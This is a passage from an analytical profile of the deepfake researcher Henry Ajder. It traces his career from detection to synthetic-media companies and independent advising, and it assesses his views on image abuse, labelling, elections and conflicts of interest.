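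Ajder's job was to shape how Metaphysic developed its technology "ethically and responsibly", according to his 2021 biography for Advertising Week. It's hard to say what that meant day to day. In *Ethics and Synthetic Media* (2021), published the day after the company's introduction, Metaphysic promised to work with artists, policymakers and others on ethical standards. That fits his role, but the document is more a statement of good intentions than a set of rules.

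Jesus College says Ajder established Synthetic Futures while he was at Metaphysic, and Metaphysic says the company initiated and sponsored it. Both can be true if he set it up as part of his job. Reface's *Synthetic Futures Launches to Promote Positive Uses of Synthetic Media* describes an open community of companies, artists, researchers and policymakers. Its members included Metaphysic, the AI video company Synthesia, the voice-cloning company Respeecher and the makers of the face-animation apps Wombo and Reface.

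The college also calls it the first organisation dedicated to ethical generative AI and synthetic media. Whether that is accurate depends on how "dedicated" is defined, because WITNESS and the Co-Creation Studio had been working together on the ethics of deepfakes since 2019.

The group gave members such as D-ID a place to publish. D-ID's *How We Got To Our Ethics Pledge*, which first appeared there, admitted that unethical use was "a big issue facing our industry". But a voluntary pledge binds only the companies that sign it, and the people who ran the Telegram bot would have been unlikely to join.

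Ajder also spoke for the group in the press. In December 2021, The Japan Times (2021) reported on a face-swapping app advertised on adult sites with the words "Deepfake porn". Google's app store had listed it as suitable for everyone. Google took the app's page down for about two weeks, then restored it with a teen rating. Ajder told the paper that many apps did take steps to prevent abuse.

He had a reasonable case. As he and Glick had written, most face-swapping apps offer only a limited set of ready-made clips. But he was also defending an industry that included his employer and the members of his group.

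The same conflict of interest affects "Just Joking!", which he was finishing while he worked at Metaphysic. The excerpt covers DeepTomCruise, Wombo and Reface without mentioning his connection to any of them. Still, it doesn't read like promotion, because Ajder and Glick praised Ume's skill but said the videos had fooled people, and wrote that the apps needed more attention.

### From detecting deepfakes to making them

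Ajder doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he went from a company that detected deepfakes to one that made synthetic media. In his Jesus College profile he mentions research roles at start-ups, universities and larger technology companies, but doesn't explain the move. His earlier writing suggests that he didn't have to change his views to make it.

In his June 2019 article for The Next Web, written while he was still at Deeptrace, he praised a project that made synthetic voices for people who had lost their speech to ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement. He used the term "greyfakes" for cases that were harder to judge. A company might recreate a dead actor respectfully or turn a dead president into a puppet for advertising. A copy of a dead parent's voice might comfort someone or stop them from recovering. He also discussed a pornography company that offered to insert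 consenting customers into its scenes, and doubted that such a service could keep out people who hadn't agreed. He called for a code of practice and a discussion of whether some areas of human life should be off limits.

He took a firmer position on tools in *Deepfake apps are here and we can't let them run amok*, which he wrote for WIRED with the author Nina Schick. Cambridge Advance Online dates it to 30 March 2021, almost three months before Metaphysic introduced itself. Ajder and Glick later summarised its argument that the more open an app is, the easier it is to misuse. An app that only puts a user's face into a few approved film clips is hard to use for abuse, while one that accepts any picture or video can be used against a colleague or an ex-partner.

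So before he took the job, he thought that some synthetic media was worth making and that companies should restrict what their tools could do. He was less keen on new laws, telling Ignatidou in 2019 that some might be necessary but that existing laws, perhaps with amendments, could deal with much of the harm.

Ajder's incentives changed between Deeptrace, which benefited when people feared deepfakes, and Metaphysic, which benefited when people were comfortable with them. To his credit, he argued for good uses of deepfakes while he worked for Deeptrace and kept talking about abuse after he joined Metaphysic.

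### *The Future Will Be Synthesised*

He returned to the subject of abuse in his BBC Radio 4 series, produced by Flora Carmichael. The BBC listing for the series' 57-minute omnibus edition, *The Future Will Be Synthesised*, opens with the question of what people want the synthetic future to look like, then turns to deepfake pornography as both the origin of the technology and a continuing harm.

The listing names three interviewees. Sam Cole of Vice found the Reddit forum and became the first journalist to report on deepfakes. The other two were the campaigner Noelle Martin and Jesselyn Cook of NBC. Ajder also interviewed a woman targeted with deepfake image abuse, and asked what could protect people from malicious uses.

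That interview added a victim's account to the counts in his two reports. The series also covered how the abuse spread from Hollywood actresses to ordinary women, which his 2020 report had described. The listing gives no source for its figure of hundreds of thousands of victims, but the figure is plausible given how many images the Telegram channels alone had held.

Jesus College describes the series as the BBC's first documentary series on the generative AI revolution. The BBC's own listing uses the older terms "deepfakes" and "synthetic media" and doesn't mention generative AI. The later description makes the series sound more like a general history of AI than the listing does, though it isn't wrong.

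In the same college profile, Ajder said he had consistently tried to get across that "the authentic isn't directly opposed to the synthetic". His examples were video game worlds, virtual influencers and AI romantic companions. He called the companions ethically ambiguous, but said people could clearly find real meaning in virtual and synthetic things.

"Authentic" can mean that a recording shows something that happened, or that an experience matters to the person who has it. A synthetic video can be authentic in the second sense without being authentic in the first. The faces in *Welcome to Chechnya* belonged to other people, but the expressions on them came from the people telling their stories. On this view, a fake nude is wrong because someone made it from a real woman's picture without her consent, and it would still be wrong if everyone who saw it knew it was fake.

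He seems to have become more comfortable with synthetic companions over time. In 2019 he worried that lifelike avatars might reduce face-to-face conversation, and that synthetic voices indistinguishable from real ones might undermine human interaction. Both harms remain possible even if people find meaning in AI companions.

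## Independent adviser to companies and governments

Ajder started his own business, Latent Space Advisory, before he joined Metaphysic or made the BBC series. The Org dates it to September 2020 and describes its services as speaking, consulting and broadcasting. He initially ran it alongside other work. In 2022 the SXSW festival's speaker page introduced him as both Metaphysic's head of policy and partnerships and an adviser to governments, companies and NGOs. Most of his advisory posts date from 2023 or later, so independent work probably became his main occupation then.

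### Latent Space Advisory

The World Economic Forum, which has published his writing, describes the firm as giving "strategic guidance to global companies and governments". Neither this description nor The Org's mentions any staff besides Ajder, so the firm may well be a one-person business. His biographies name many organisations he advises but don't distinguish the firm's paying clients from bodies that gave him a seat on a panel.

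His interviews give some idea of what he tells clients. In 2024 he told TechInformed that companies should first ask whether AI would improve the results they care about, rather than adopt it just to show shareholders that they are innovating. He said they should then work through the whole process, from the first idea to the end user, checking, for example, whether the privacy policy covers the customer data they plan to use and what happens to their product when the supplier updates its model.

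He gave similar advice in European Business Magazine's *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, where he warned against "a solution looking for a problem". The interview is undated but probably from 2023, because he said generative AI had taken off about a year earlier.

This advice is sensible but fairly general, and his advice on fraud is more specific. He told TechInformed that companies should guard against cloned voices by having several points of contact and a checklist that more than one person must complete before a large transfer. These checks can work even when nobody can tell that the voice is fake.

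### The advisory roles

The only dated list of his roles comes from Champions Speakers. Other biographies support much of it, but he or his agents probably supplied the text for most of them.

Ajder's technology clients have quite different interests. He sits on the advisory council of Reality Labs, the part of Meta that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. The Org calls the council global, while Cyber Security Speakers calls it European. Synthesia, a former member of his Synthetic Futures group, sells software that makes videos with AI presenters. Investors valued it at $2.1 billion in early 2025, according to *Synthesia (company)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. GetReal Security sells protection against deepfakes and impersonation. SecurityWeek's *GetReal Security Raises $17.5 Million to Tackle Gen-AI Threats* names Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, as a co-founder.

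Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative promotes content provenance, which is information attached to a file that records its origin and any edits. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings companies, academics and campaigners together to agree on good practice. EY is a large accounting and consulting firm.

People at all three organizations have praised his work. Claire Leibowicz, head of AI and media at the Partnership on AI, called him a "sharp and thoughtful advisor" in a testimonial on A-Speakers, another booking agency. On the same site, EY's Catriona Campbell said his knowledge had been essential to the firm's clients, which suggests that he works with them as well as with EY. Champions Speakers has testimonials from a senior director at Adobe's initiative and from the head of public policy at the dating app Bumble, who credits him with informing business and regulatory strategy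 and shaping safety practices. The agencies chose these quotations to promote him, but they are better evidence than a line in a biography because they come from people who say they have used his advice.

His work for public bodies is less clearly documented. Champions Speakers and The Org both name the Home Office, while other profiles refer only to the British government. The University of Reading describes him as advising the House of Lords, but Jesus College mentions only a keynote speech there. The Org also connects him with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers with no official role in making law. The University of Reading may have meant that group.

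Jesus College and *Scientist*, a profile from the European Parliament's European Science-Media Hub, both describe Ajder as a strategic adviser to the European Commission. Neither gives a date or department, and the agency's list doesn't include the Commission. He was a contributing expert to working groups at OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy observatory, which is a smaller role than "adviser to the OECD" suggests. The World Economic Forum's profile confirms that he writes for the Forum but doesn't mention the two advisory roles there that the agency lists.

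| Organisation | Role | Year in the agency's list | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reality Labs | Advisory council member | 2022 | Jesus College |
| Adobe | Adviser | 2023 | Testimonial from its Content Authenticity Initiative |
| Partnership on AI | Adviser on AI and media integrity | 2023 | Testimonial on A-Speakers |
| EY | "AI Luminary" adviser | 2023 | Testimonial on A-Speakers |
| UK Home Office | AI adviser | 2023 | The Org |
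| OECD.AI | Contributing expert to two working groups | 2024 | The Org names one group |
| World Economic Forum | Adviser to two initiatives | 2024 | The Org names one initiative |
| Synthesia | Strategic adviser | 2025 | The Org |
| GetReal Security | Adviser | 2025 | The Org |
| European Commission | Strategic adviser | Not listed | Jesus College |

Private advice seldom leaves a public record, and the agency's list doesn't connect any of these roles to a particular report, rule or product. It's reasonable to believe that he holds or held them, but it's unknown how much any of these organisations changed because of him.

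### Cambridge, speaking and recent work

Jesus College's website lists Ajder as a senior research associate at its Intellectual Forum. The Hub's profile includes "visiting" in the title, so this is probably not a regular staff job. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, also at Cambridge, lists him as an affiliate, but the World Economic Forum's profile gives his title there as "Visiting Researcher".

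Sources also differ on his role in Cambridge's Generative AI in Business programme, and "co-creator" is the safest description. Champions Speakers uses that term and gives the date as 2024. The World Economic Forum says he co-leads the programme, and Hi Cue Speakers, another agency, says he leads it. Cambridge Advance Online's profile of him supports a teaching role but doesn't show how senior it is.

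Speaking is a large part of his work. Champions Speakers reports a five-star rating across 24 events in 2023, and Executive Speakers advertises a fee of $20,000 to $30,000, though he may well speak for less, or for nothing, at universities and public bodies.

Ajder's most recent roles with known dates are the two from 2025, at Synthesia and GetReal. SXSW London's speaker biography names Synthesia among his clients, so it was probably written in 2025 or 2026. His main interviews on misuse, labelling and elections date from 2021 to 2024.

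### Making abusive tools hard to find

In October 2021 Ajder told Angler that malicious deepfake tools were like Pandora's box. If someone takes down one site, another appears, because the code is public and anyone can rebuild it. Many of the tools are harmful adaptations of harmless ones, such as software for making AI art, so banning everything that could make a deepfake would destroy a lot of legitimate work.

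He instead proposed "creating friction". App stores and platforms would remove abusive tools, especially ones disguised as something else, and internet providers might block the remaining sites. Some tools would move to the dark web, where most people would never find them. He admitted that this might sound bleak, since determined users would still find the tools.

The argument depends on how many abusers are casual. The popularity of the easy-to-use Telegram bot described in his 2020 report suggests that many are. But someone with a grudge against a particular woman has more reason to keep looking, so friction would probably reduce the total number of fakes more than it would reduce the most targeted abuse.

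Jezebel interviewed Ajder for *Deepfake Porn Is Getting Easier and Easier to Make* about a website he had discovered that made sexual deepfakes far easier to produce. The article pointed out that taking down a domain does not remove the technology behind it. In the interview, Ajder preferred the term "deepfake image abuse" to "deepfake porn".

He also wanted prosecutions. He told Angler that the law should treat making such images to share, or sharing them, as akin to sexual harassment or assault. He favoured criminal law because the state would bring the case, whereas a civil suit leaves that to the victim. The sponsors of the DEFIANCE Act used his 96% figure, but their bill would create the kind of civil claim he thought less useful. The two approaches are compatible.

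He was wary of awareness campaigns because they might teach people that the tools exist. Press coverage of the fake-nude app in 2019 sent it a rush of visitors, which supports his concern.

In the interview, Ajder said non-consensual image abuse was still the vast majority of malicious uses, "again in the 90-95 % region". He didn't explain where this figure came from, and it isn't directly comparable to the 2019 figure, which was a share of all the deepfake videos his team had found, including harmless ones.

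He later developed the idea of friction more systematically. According to his World Economic Forum profile, he wrote an article that used a "perverse customer journey" to show how bad actors misuse generative AI and where others can best intervene. In marketing, a customer journey is the series of steps from hearing about a product to using it. For a fake-nude app, the steps might be seeing an advert, finding the app, paying for it, uploading a photograph and sharing the result. Each step depends on a different company, such as an advertising network, an app store or a payment processor, and any of them could refuse to help. His 2021 proposals fit this model well.

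The volume of Grok images that Conger and colleagues reported supports Ajder's belief that easy access leads to more abuse. But Grok is a harder case for his plan, which relied on platforms to remove other people's malicious tools, because Grok was part of the platform. Only the platform's owner, or a regulator able to put pressure on the owner, could make it harder to access.

In December 2025 the British government promised to ban "nudify" apps, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes, social engineering working together to 'break human judgment'*. This ban is narrower than the general one Ajder opposed, since it targets apps built only to undress people, which have no harmless use to protect. It might not cover a general chatbot that can do the same thing.

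### Labels and content provenance

Ajder bases his case for labelling on what he calls a right to know. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Henry Ajder on generative AI* (2023), he said regulation should settle when people need to be told that AI made the content they are seeing or took part in a decision. This would depend on context. Cinema audiences already expect synthetic images and may not need a label, but someone looking at video evidence in court needs to know. He expected the EU's AI Act to cover watermarking of AI-generated content.

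Content provenance is one way to provide that knowledge. A camera or editing program attaches a record to the file that viewers can check later. This helps honest people prove that their material is real, which would have been useful in a case like Gabon's. It works much less well against people who want to deceive, since they can use tools that attach no record or strip it out. A missing record proves very little while most genuine files also lack one.

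It also barely helps the victims in Ajder's two reports, since the images harm them even when everyone knows they are fake. In interviews, he has treated the two problems separately, proposing to make image abuse harder to commit and to prosecute it, and to give people a right to know when everyday content is synthetic.

### Deepfakes and elections

Early in June 2024, about a month before Britain's general election, TechInformed asked Ajder whether it would be the country's first "deepfake election". He said that was fair, given how much content people were making, but "the evidence to say that it will swing the vote is lacking", and no study had concluded that a deepfake had cost anyone a seat.

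Ajder discussed a fake recording of the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, calling for pro-Palestinian marches on Remembrance Day. He thought Khan was right to worry about violence but doubted that the clip would affect the mayoral election, because it appealed to people who already believed such things about him. He also called audio "by far the most potent deepfake type". He argued that people judge sound less well than pictures and that journalists struggle to verify a supposedly leaked recording.

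Later research mostly supports his caution. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) tested new deepfakes made with a professional actor and found that participants judged them about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. If fake videos are no more convincing than false articles, there is less reason to expect them to decide an election that false articles could not. The result does not support his view that audio is especially potent, although how hard a leak is to verify is a separate question from how believable it sounds.

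Barari and colleagues also found a different kind of harm, in that participants often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the footage showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. The Malaysian minister's supporters reacted similarly to the tape in 2019.

Their experiment measured belief rather than votes, and nearly all other easy measures also fail to capture votes. *Stolen Faces* (Steel and colleagues, 2026) described at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used AI to change the voices and lip movements of real influencers, in order to inflame Canadians about the trade war with the United States. The accounts had posted 3,201 videos since 7 August 2026, a period that included Quebec's election, and drawn 22.1 million views. That averages about 6,900 views per video, but views don't show that anyone changed their mind.

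Ajder's statement was therefore reasonable when he made it, and neither study overturns it. But it is about a lack of evidence, and this kind of evidence is very hard to get. To show that a deepfake made a candidate lose, researchers would have to separate its effect from everything else in the campaign, and in a close race even a small effect could matter.

### Can he be independent?

Ajder advises Synthesia, which sells synthetic media, and GetReal, which sells protection from it. He has also advised governments that decide how to regulate both. Adobe, another of his clients, invested £10 million in Synthesia in April 2025, according to *Synthesia (company)*. Adobe would have an interest in any advice he gave officials about requiring provenance records, and Synthesia would have an interest in any advice about making toolmakers liable for misuse.

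An adviser with many industry clients may, without being dishonest, come to give their problems more weight than other people's. In 2023, when he was already advising Adobe and Meta, Ajder told the European Science-Media Hub that AI needed regulation but that unreasonable hurdles would drive founders out of the EU. Technology companies often make the same argument, so the remark shows why the question of his clients' influence comes up. It doesn't prove that they influenced him, because many people with no clients believe the same thing.

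Ajder's clients include toolmakers and detection companies. Their opposing interests don't cancel out, because both do better if people think synthetic media is important, as does Ajder as a professional speaker on the subject.

However, an adviser who works with toolmakers, detection companies and governments can learn things that an outsider can't. A toolmaker knows which safeguards its customers get around, and a detection company sees attacks that victims never make public. Officials who consulted only people without such contacts would avoid conflicts of interest, but they might get worse advice. Ajder's speaking income also makes him less dependent on any one client.

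His public record up to 2024 is fairly reassuring. He played down the effect of deepfakes on elections when alarm would have been better for business. He also told TechInformed that no detection tool "gets it right every time", and mentioned his own past work in detection. He said this before he joined GetReal, so it doesn't show how he talks about detection now.

He is open about whom he works for. The SXSW page listed his job at Metaphysic alongside his advice to governments, and TechInformed named EY, Adobe, Meta and the European Commission as organisations he had advised. But the 2021 interview with Angler, in which he argued against banning deepfake technology, introduced him as a speaker and adviser and didn't mention Metaphysic, where he took a job that year. He may not have started yet, or the interviewer may have left the job out.

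The lists of Ajder's clients don't give the terms on which he advises them. Start-ups often pay advisers in shares, which would give him a stake in a company's success, but neither Champions Speakers nor The Org says whether Synthesia or GetReal pays him this way. They also don't explain what he does when a government asks him about a rule that would affect a client. He may have declared his interests privately to the public bodies he advises, as many of them require. The public can see from the clients' names where a conflict of interest could arise, but not how large it would be.
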